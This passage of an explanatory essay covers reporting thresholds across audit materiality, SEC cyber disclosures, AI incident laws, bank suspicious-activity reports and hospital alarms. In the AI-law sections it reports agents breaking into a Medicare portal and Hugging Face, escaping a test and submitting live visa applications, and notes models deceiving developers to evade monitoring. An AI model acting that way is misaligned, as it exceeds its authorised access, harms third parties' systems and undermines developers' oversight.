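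No published test appears to check directly whether a model can apply SAB 99 as auditors must, by keeping an error fixed, changing the circumstances and seeing whether the model's judgment changes when it should. Each row of the table above could easily become a short case file that states the $4 million error outright, so that failing to find it cannot affect the result. In a second version, the model would have to find the error first, and the difference between the two scores would show how much of the difficulty comes from finding it.

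The cases should come in pairs, such as a loan that requires a profit of $97 million and one that requires $60 million. A model that associates loan conditions with materiality will flag both, as will a model that flags everything. Either model would get one of the two right, so a pair should earn credit only when both judgments are correct. Other pairs could place an error at 4.9% and 5.1% of profit in otherwise harmless circumstances. Different verdicts on these would suggest that the model is applying the 5% rule and little else.

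## Laws that require incidents and suspicions to be reported

An auditor who finds a doubtful error first takes it to the company's management. Some laws require a company to tell outsiders, usually a regulator or the public, within days. Legislators cannot look at each case, so they have to write a threshold that thousands of companies can apply themselves.

### How legal thresholds are built

Some thresholds depend on what has already happened. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. People can usually agree on whether someone died, but when two systems make the same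 mistake, luck can determine whether each one crosses the threshold.

Other thresholds are numbers. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. American hospitals must report a leak of health records within 60 days if it affects 500 people or more, and they submit a log of smaller leaks once a year. A few lines of code can apply a number, but the number doesn't change with circumstances. The $10,000 limit dates from the early 1970s and would be more than $70,000 at today's prices. Customers can also deliberately stay below it, such as by depositing $18,000 as $9,000 on each of two days. Congress made this a crime, and banks have to look for it, so even a rule based on a number needs some judgment.

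Words such as "material" and "suspicious" leave the company to judge what it must report. They cover cases that nobody foresaw, but two careful companies may apply them differently.

Every rule also has a deadline, and the event that starts the clock can matter more than the number of days.

| Rule | What a company must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cyber incident | The company decides that the incident is material | 4 business days |
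| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system | The provider becomes aware of it | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an advanced AI model | The developer discovers it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | The developer determines that it occurred | 72 hours |
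| Suspicious-activity report | A suspected crime involving $5,000 or more | The bank detects the facts behind the suspicion | 30 days, or 60 if it has no suspect |

A company that takes six weeks to decide whether a cyberattack is material and then files within four business days takes longer to report than a bank that uses its full 30 days.

### The SEC's rule on cyber incidents

Since December 2023, most companies listed in the United States have had to disclose material cyber incidents on Form 8-K, the form for news that cannot wait until the next quarterly report. Companies judge whether an incident is material as they would any other fact, by whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains that Item 1.05 of the form gives a company four business days to disclose an incident after determining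 that it was material.

Suppose a company discovers on Monday 2 March that someone has copied its customer database. It spends a week finding out what the database contained and which customers might leave, and decides on Tuesday 10 March that the theft is material. It must file by Monday 16 March, even if the attack happened in January.

A company could exploit this by putting off its decision, so the SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that the company may not hold back its report because an investigation is still running. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that if a board committee makes the decision, postponing the committee's meeting past the time it normally takes to convene would be an unreasonable delay.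 The only real allowance for delaying a report is a narrow one for disclosures that would endanger national security or public safety.

A company that knows an incident is material must file even if it has not yet determined the impact. It must say so in the form, then amend the form once it has determined the impact.

In the first months, companies filed too much under Item 1.05. Microsoft used it in January 2024 to disclose that hackers had read some employees' email, though it wrote that the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024) found that many of the filings in the first five months came from companies that had not yet determined whether their incident was material. These companies had the same incentive to disclose too much that the Supreme Court worried about in *TSC*.

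Erik Gerding, then the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, responded in May 2024 with *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*. He encouraged companies to disclose immaterial incidents, and incidents whose materiality they had not yet determined, under another heading, such as Item 8.01, which is for other events. He argued that cyber incidents are so common that if all of them appeared under Item 1.05, investors might mistake immaterial ones for material ones "and vice versa". Mistaking a material incident for an immaterial one is the more harmful error, and alert fatigue makes it more likely.

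Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that disclosed a new incident from April 2024 onwards, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. If all 41 had used Item 1.05, at most 37% of the filings under that heading would have concerned an incident that the company considered material. With Gerding's solution, investors can still read all 41 reports, and they can see from the heading which incidents the company considers material.

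The solution lets a company that would rather not call an attack material disclose it under the milder heading, Item 8.01, and still look open. But Gerding pointed out that the company must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the attack is material, and then has four business days to file again if it is. His statement has no legal force, and the count of filings does not show whether the 26 companies judged correctly.

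### AI incident laws in December 2026

Laws on AI incidents are newer. In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI (models that people use for many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets out one of the Act's two separate reporting duties. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit or medical devices (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* lists the final deadlines as 15, 10 and 2 days. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the first report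 may be incomplete. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, in most cases to as late as December 2027.

Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also includes near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that under the Code developers use near misses to identify risks and decide when to reassess their safety measures, but have to report only serious incidents. Auditors similarly list errors that are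 far too small to include in their opinion.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, which must result either from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth requires no harm and occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

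New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both set a shorter deadline than California's, 72 hours, but use essentially the same definition of an incident. New York's legislature first passed a broader version, which would have covered a model acting without a user's request if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a developer would have had to report some near misses.

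In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. No federal law clearly requires American developers to report such incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that an official was then assigned to design a reporting process and that three federal agencies published voluntary practices.

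### The Medicare portal incident

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

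OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office a week after that.

None of the AI laws above clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. The table shows why, and when a report would have been due under each law if it had applied and its reporting period had started on 12 August.

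| Rule | Did it require a report? | Hypothetical deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No. A research agent is not a high-risk system, and none of the listed harms occurred | 27 August |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Doubtful. None of the listed harms occurred, but the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | No. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion | 27 August |
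| New York's RAISE Act | No. It was not yet in force, and its definition is essentially the same as California's | 15 August |

SB 53's provision on deception does not fit either, because it covers models that deceive their own developer, and the agent got past the defences of someone else's server. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the American definition, including a more serious one in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said this incident also fell below the threshold.

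Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's definition covers the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta doubt that it does, because the break-in caused none of the listed harms and the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report it, but that the rule may not cover future incidents of this kind. OpenAI reported the break-in anyway, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

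In the Medicare case, the email arrived 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI was unaware of the breach for the first 54. The faster deadlines start at discovery, so they could have shortened only the remaining 29 days. LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the American state laws also do not specify what evidence a developer has to keep or what investigation has to follow a report.

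A deadline could have shortened the other 29 days. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. It had let doubt about the details delay a message whose importance did not depend on them. The SEC's rule and Article 73 both address this problem by allowing incomplete reports. The choice of recipient also mattered, because when a message reaches a public inbox at 2.42 in the morning, nobody with the authority to act has seen it.

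The breach did little direct harm. It mattered mainly because an agent that had attacked a government server in response to a routine research task might do so again where it could cause more harm. The Supreme Court's test in *Basic v. Levinson*, which multiplies probability by magnitude, could take this risk into account, but a threshold that requires a death or a billion dollars of damage cannot.

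Several governments and companies now want lower reporting thresholds. An Australian government review recommended that the country "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and incidents in which agents hack other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In August, Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

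If legislators go too far in this direction, they will have the SEC's problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards that covers a very broad range of cases. One entry, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), describes users being unable to upload files for about four hours and records no harm beyond inconvenience. Researchers may want such cases in a database, but an official who received them all as incident reports would soon stop reading closely. One compromise is to require developers to keep a log of near misses that regulators can inspect, and to reserve immediate reports for cases where someone outside the company needs to act. The Medicare breach would have qualified for an immediate report, since the portal had a security flaw that its owner did not know about.

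Language models already help to sort AI incidents. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses one to rate the severity of the harm. But there appears to be no published test of whether models can apply the reporting thresholds in Item 1.05, the AI Act or SB 53. The Medicare breach would make a good test case because SB 53 did not require a report, but the Australian agency still needed to know. A model should recognise both facts, because one that escalated only what the law requires would have the same flaw as the law.

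### Suspicious-activity reports

Banks have worked under a much lower threshold for decades. An American bank must file a suspicious-activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from a crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and investigators from many other agencies can search it.

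A café might usually deposit $3,000 in cash a week, then one week deposit $9,500 on each of three days and send the money abroad the same afternoon. The bank looks at what it knows about the café and files a report if it can find no reasonable explanation, such as a sale of equipment. It does not have to prove a crime, and it is not allowed to tell the café about the report.

A bank risks little by filing a needless report, because the law protects it from lawsuits by customers it reports and regulators rarely object, but failing to file a required report can lead to large penalties. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain adequate controls, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. FinCEN's share was $1.3 billion, partly for suspicious transactions that the bank had not reported.

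### The "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007) that heavy fines for missed reports can reduce the information that banks provide.

In his model, a bank monitors transactions, which costs it money, and forms a suspicion about each one. The government can't observe how carefully the bank looked or how strong its suspicion was, only whether it filed a report. Investigators then decide where to spend their limited effort. If they find laundering in a transaction that the bank didn't report, they fine the bank.

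A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. A bank handles 10,000 transactions, and its monitoring sorts them into three groups:

- 100 look very suspicious, and 40% of these are laundering, which makes 40 cases.
- 900 look slightly odd, and 2% are laundering, which makes 18 cases.
- 9,000 look ordinary, and 0.1% are laundering, which makes 9 cases.

Each report costs the bank $100. If the bank fails to report laundering, the government has a 10% chance of finding out and imposing a fine *F*. For a transaction with probability *p* of being laundering, the expected fine for staying silent is *p* × 0.10 × *F*. The bank reports when this is more than $100, which means when *p* > $1,000 / *F*. This is the rule *p* > *c* / *L* again, but with the bank's own costs in place of society's.

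Investigators have time to check 100 transactions. Because every report looks the same to them, they choose at random among the reports, or among all transactions if there are no reports.

| Fine | Bank reports if *p* is above | Reports | Laundering cases reported | Cases found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8 |
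| $2 million | 0.05% | 10,000 | 67 | 0.7 |

As the fine rises from $10,000 to $2 million, the bank's sensitivity increases from 60% to 100%, so a regulator who looked only at missed reports would think the higher fine was working. But when the bank reports every transaction, investigators find almost nothing, because they have to pick which ones to investigate at random, just as they would if it reported none. The bank also has no reason to keep monitoring, since it will report each transaction whatever it learns.

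The pressure on the bank to report depends on the chance of being caught as well as the size of the fine. If investigators get better at finding unreported laundering and the chance of discovery rises from 10% to 60%, a $10,000 fine has the same effect on the bank as a $60,000 fine had before. The bank then starts to report slightly odd transactions too, so an agency that improves its detection may need to lower its fines.

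Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee makes the bank pay for the attention its reports take up. In the example, suppose Congress will not reduce the $100,000 fine. A fee of $900 raises the cost of a report from $100 to $1,000 and the bank's threshold from 1% back to 10%, so the bank again reports only the 100 most suspicious transactions.

The same thing can happen to an AI system that monitors transactions or other agents. If its developer penalises misses heavily in training and false flags hardly at all, the system will learn to flag nearly everything.

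### How many reports anyone uses

Takáts found that American data fitted his model. Penalties rose after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks' reports increased from about 81,000 in 1997 to more than 520,000 in 2005, but prosecutions for money laundering fell. Prosecutions may also have fallen because federal investigators moved to counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

The number of reports has kept rising. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day, from banks and other businesses such as casinos and money-transfer firms.

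Only a small share of reports of suspicious activity lead to any visible response. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about 2017. Those banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If that share held for all 19 banks, every 1,000 alerts led to about 40 reports and one or two follow-ups. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities in Europe investigated about 10% of such reports further.

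These figures probably understate how useful the reports are. The institute's members would like to file fewer of them, and its survey could not count cases where an investigator used a report without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used reports from banks between 2015 and 2018. That figure counts everyone who had used the reports at all, so most reports could still have gone unread.

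The two sets of figures also reflect two ways of using a report. Takáts assumes that reports compete for investigators' attention, as they do when someone has to read them as they arrive. Over-flagging does the most damage in that case. An investigator who already has a suspect can instead search FinCEN's database for the name, and a report from three years ago may supply a missing account number. An extra report does little harm to the others in such a search, although the bank still spends time on it and it exposes the private affairs of a customer who is probably innocent.

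Real reports also contain more than the yes or no in the model. The bank describes in writing what it saw and why that seemed suspicious, so investigators can prioritize the stronger cases. An AI system could also attach a probability to each flag. In the example, investigators who knew which 100 of the 10,000 reports had a probability of 40% would find 40 cases even with the $2 million fine. But the probabilities would have to be calibrated, and a system under the same pressure as the bank might learn to exaggerate them.

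American regulators have begun to discourage defensive filing. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a bank need not file a report merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to $10,000, and confirmed that it need not document a decision not to file. Many banks had been writing up each of these decisions in case an examiner questioned it later, which could make not filing about as much work as filing. The guidance makes it less work for a bank to leave a harmless transaction unreported, but it does not adopt Takáts's proposals to lower fines and charge for reports.

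## Hospital alarms and clinical significance

A hospital alarm is useful only if someone reaches the bedside in time, whereas a bank's report can still help an investigator after years in a database. Each visit to the bedside also takes a nurse or doctor away from other patients. Hospitals record what happens after an alarm, so researchers can count the deaths, the false alarms and the alerts that doctors dismiss.

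### Changes that matter to patients

Suppose patients with bad knees rate their pain from 0 to 100. In a trial with 2,000 patients in each group, a new drug lowers the average rating by 2 points more than a placebo does. With so many patients, even this small difference is statistically significant. But as *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* explains, statistical significance depends partly on the number of patients, so it does not establish that the drug helps anyone much.

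Doctors use the minimal clinically important difference to judge this. *The anchor design of anchor-based method* reports that Jaeschke and Guyatt defined it in 1989 as the smallest difference that patients perceive as beneficial and that would, without troublesome side effects and excessive cost, call for a change in their treatment. Researchers often estimate it by comparing the scores with a separate measure, called an anchor, such as patients' answers to whether they feel better. If those who say "a little better" have improved by 12 points on average, the important difference is about 12, and the drug's 2 points are far below it.

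A change can also be important but too small to detect. If a patient's ratings vary by 15 points from day to day while the knee stays the same, a doctor cannot tell from one questionnaire whether a 12-point improvement is real. Repeating the questionnaire would reduce this doubt but not change how much improvement matters to the patient. Some researchers calculate the important difference from the spread of the scores alone, which leaves out what patients value.

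Many researchers have since shortened the 1989 definition. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* quotes a review in which 65 of the 95 articles that defined the threshold left out the part about side effects, cost and changing treatment. The shortened definition covers only the smallest change that patients consider important. That isn't enough to decide what to do, because a 12-point improvement may justify a daily exercise but not an operation.

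### Test results that call for a phone call

Laboratory staff usually see test results without seeing the patient. In 1972 George Lundberg introduced the idea of a critical value, a result so abnormal that the patient's life may be in danger. Laboratories phone these results through instead of leaving them in the file. According to *Critical insights*, one study found that nearly two-thirds of these alerts led doctors to change their decisions or the treatment.

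Hospitals have no agreed list of limits for critical laboratory results. Pathologists and clinicians at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok agree on theirs every one or two years, according to *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*. A hospital in Palma de Mallorca reports by phone any blood glucose below 2.2 or above 25 mmol/L. Its laboratory and medical staff chose their limits after considering the medical literature, the diseases common in the region and the hospital's specialties, according to *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol*.

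The limits for reporting a test result can depend on the time of day. Too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart, and a normal level is roughly 3.5 to 5 mmol/L. *A New Perspective to Longstanding Challenges with Outpatient Hyperkalemia* compares two Canadian provinces' rules for reporting high potassium in patients who are not in hospital. In Ontario, laboratories phone at any hour if the level is above 6.6, but report a level from 6.2 to 6.6 only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. In Calgary, Alberta, the laboratory notifies the doctor of any level above 6.2, whatever the hour.

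Ontario's rule makes some sense under the *c* / *L* threshold. A call at night is more disruptive because it wakes someone, and it prevents less additional harm because a call in the morning would still prevent much of it. But waiting until morning depends on the patient's heart not failing in the next eleven hours.

### Early-warning scores

In most patients who deteriorate in hospital, several measurements drift at once, rather than one becoming extreme. British hospitals combine these measurements into a score called NEWS2. Nurses record the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) specifies a response to each level of the score.

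| Score | How often nurses check | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Nobody, beyond routine checks |
| 1 to 4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A nurse, who decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any single measurement | At least every hour | Usually a ward doctor, urgently |
| 5 or 6 | At least every hour | A ward doctor or specialist nurse, urgently, who decides whether to call the critical-care team |
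| 7 or more | Continuously | A team with critical-care skills, as an emergency |

With several levels of escalation, a slightly abnormal score takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and staff call the emergency team only for the worst scores. The designers worried that an overly sensitive score would cause alert fatigue and that one not sensitive enough would fail to trigger a response. In the original 2012 version, a single measurement scoring 3 counted as much as a total of 5. A later analysis of a large set of patients found that escalating on every such measurement would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more of the patients who came to harm. The College therefore gave a single score of 3 less weight.

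Sudden confusion scores 3, but staff often don't know whether a new patient is always confused. It therefore also requires them to assume that the confusion is new until someone confirms otherwise. A nurse's or doctor's concern about a patient overrides a low score.

Even a correct reading can mean different things in different patients. For example, a man with chronic lung disease might have an oxygen saturation of 90% while breathing ordinary air, with his other measurements normal. On the usual NEWS2 scale, 90% scores 3 and a doctor should see him urgently. But earlier blood tests have shown that he has hypercapnic respiratory failure, which means his lungs do not clear enough carbon dioxide. When such patients need extra oxygen, doctors aim for a saturation of 88 to 92%, and NEWS2 has a separate scale for them, on which he scores 0.

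Now suppose a nurse sees the 90%, gives him oxygen, and his saturation rises to 97%. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives these totals:

| Reading, with everything else normal | Usual scale | Scale for his condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, breathing air | 3 | 0 |
| 97%, on extra oxygen | 2 | 5 |

The reading that would reassure staff about most patients calls for an urgent response in his case, because too much oxygen can make carbon dioxide build up dangerously in his blood. The College added the second scale after hearing that the original score could encourage staff to give these patients oxygen until their readings looked normal. The wrong baseline had therefore caused false alarms and could also lead staff to harm patients.

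A qualified clinician has to choose the second scale and record the decision in the patient's notes. As with the loan agreement that made a $4 million error material, the deciding fact is not in the reading itself, so a system given only the readings would misjudge this man's case both times.

### The Epic sepsis model

NEWS2 is simple enough for a nurse to add up on paper. Hospitals with electronic records can instead use software to calculate a patient's risk from hundreds of entries. One of the most widely used of these programs predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals turned it on.

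The first large independent test of Epic's sepsis model had discouraging results. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) retrospectively examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model, which scored each patient every 15 minutes, had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This was much lower than Epic had reported.

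At the alert level the researchers tested, a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18% of the total. These included 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Picking 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model caught less than twice as many as random selection would have.

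Even these figures overstate the model's usefulness. Doctors were already giving timely antibiotics to most of the 843. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis that doctors had not treated in time. Most of the model's correct alerts would therefore have added little to what the Supreme Court called the "total mix" of information. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it sometimes predicted sepsis partly because a doctor already suspected it.

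The disagreement with Epic was partly over the reference standard. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals write those codes to get paid, and the codes are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own past patients instead of using the same weights everywhere, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. Its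 AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of the cases.

| Health system | Cut-off score | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
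| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

The same score means different things in different hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of large specialist hospitals, where patients are more complicated and sepsis tends to begin later (a median of 7 to 9 hours after arrival, compared with 4 to 5 hours at the other two sites).

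The last two columns differ so much because the first of them is calculated per patient and the second per alert. In Oregon, about one flagged patient in four developed sepsis at some point during the stay. But the model scores patients every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts, and most of these do not come shortly before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies score only each patient's highest prediction. That suits a watchlist that staff review once, but the last column better reflects what a nurse experiences when every alert goes to their phone. Silencing the model for eight hours after each alert reduced the number of alerts considerably, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

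The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Under the reference standard, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt doctors to order them, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

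### Comparing cut-offs by net benefit

A hospital that has to choose a cut-off can ask whether the cases it finds are worth the false alarms. Decision-curve analysis puts both on one scale, called net benefit:

net benefit = *TP* / *n* − (*FP* / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* patients. The threshold probability *p*ₜ is the lowest risk of sepsis at which staff would want to check a patient, and it equals *c* / *L* from the first section. Someone with a threshold of 5% is willing to check 19 patients without sepsis to find one with it. Each false alarm therefore counts as 0.05 / 0.95, or one nineteenth, of a case found.

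In Oregon, the model's false-positive rate was 12%. Of every 1,000 patients, 64 had sepsis. The cut-off of 29 found 38 of them and raised 112 false alarms. Suppose a higher cut-off would find only 26 cases but raise only 47 false alarms (both numbers are invented). With a threshold of 5%, the net benefit of the lower cut-off is 38 − 112 / 19, or about 32 per 1,000 patients.

| Policy, per 1,000 patients | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit if *p*ₜ is 5% | Net benefit if *p*ₜ is 20% |
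|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off | 38 | 112 | 32 | 10 |
| Higher cut-off | 26 | 47 | 24 | 14 |
| Check everyone | 64 | 936 | 15 | −170 |
| Check no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower cut-off is better if a check is a quick look at the chart, and the higher one is better if it means blood tests and a course of antibiotics. Moving to the higher cut-off avoids 65 false alarms but misses 12 more cases, so it is better when *p*ₜ is above 12 / 77, or about 16%. A decision curve plots each policy's net benefit across a range of thresholds, so doctors who disagree about *p*ₜ can see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

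The bottom two rows matter because a model with some skill can still be useless. On the 2021 figures, Epic's original model at its cut-off of 6 was better than both simple policies only if the minimum risk at which staff would check a patient was between about 5.4% and 12%. Staff with a lower threshold would have done better to check everyone, and those with a higher one to switch the alerts off.

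### How staff respond to frequent alerts

Net benefit counts every true positive as a case found, but the patient gains only if someone responds. Doctors usually don't respond to alerts about drugs. Many systems show a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, and the doctor can override it with a click. Doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 such warnings, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Other recent studies found override rates of 91 to 96%, and two of three early studies found 88% and 95%, so the rate has hardly changed in twenty years of development.

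If nine warnings in ten are irrelevant to the patient, a careful doctor will dismiss nine in ten, so a high override rate does not prove fatigue. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that 85 to 99% of alarms in intensive care can be false or clinically insignificant, and ignoring those does no harm in itself. To measure fatigue, researchers have to compare how staff respond at different volumes of alerts.

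Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York responded to reminders about things like vaccines and cancer screening. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million of these reminders over three and a half years. They were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

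If acceptance drops 30% with each additional reminder per visit, adding reminders reduces the total number accepted. The typical clinician received about three reminders per visit and accepted about 20% of them, or about 60 per 100 visits. With four per visit, acceptance would drop to 14% and the total to 56. With five, it would drop to 9.8% and the total to 49. This calculation assumes that the difference between clinicians would also appear if one clinician received more reminders, which Ancker and colleagues could not test directly.

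One study tested whether people get used to an alert over time by following six new reminders from the month they appeared. Acceptance did not steadily decline. An earlier study it cites found a decline from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks for alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. A review of many systems, however, found no link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. There is stronger evidence that people pay less attention when they get too many alerts at once, especially repeated ones, than that they respond less to any alert as it ages. If overload is the main problem, removing the useless alerts around an old one will help more than redesigning it.

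*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients continuously, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. In some cases, nurses had deliberately disabled the alarms.

### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

Before switching on its Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in northern California, planned for the staff who would respond to the alerts. The system estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Kaiser began a trial run at two hospitals in 2013. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes how Kaiser set up a "workload and threshold" group to weigh the system's sensitivity against the work it would create.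 Kaiser chose to send alerts at a risk of 8%, which meant staff would evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who was deteriorating. The clinicians considered this acceptable.

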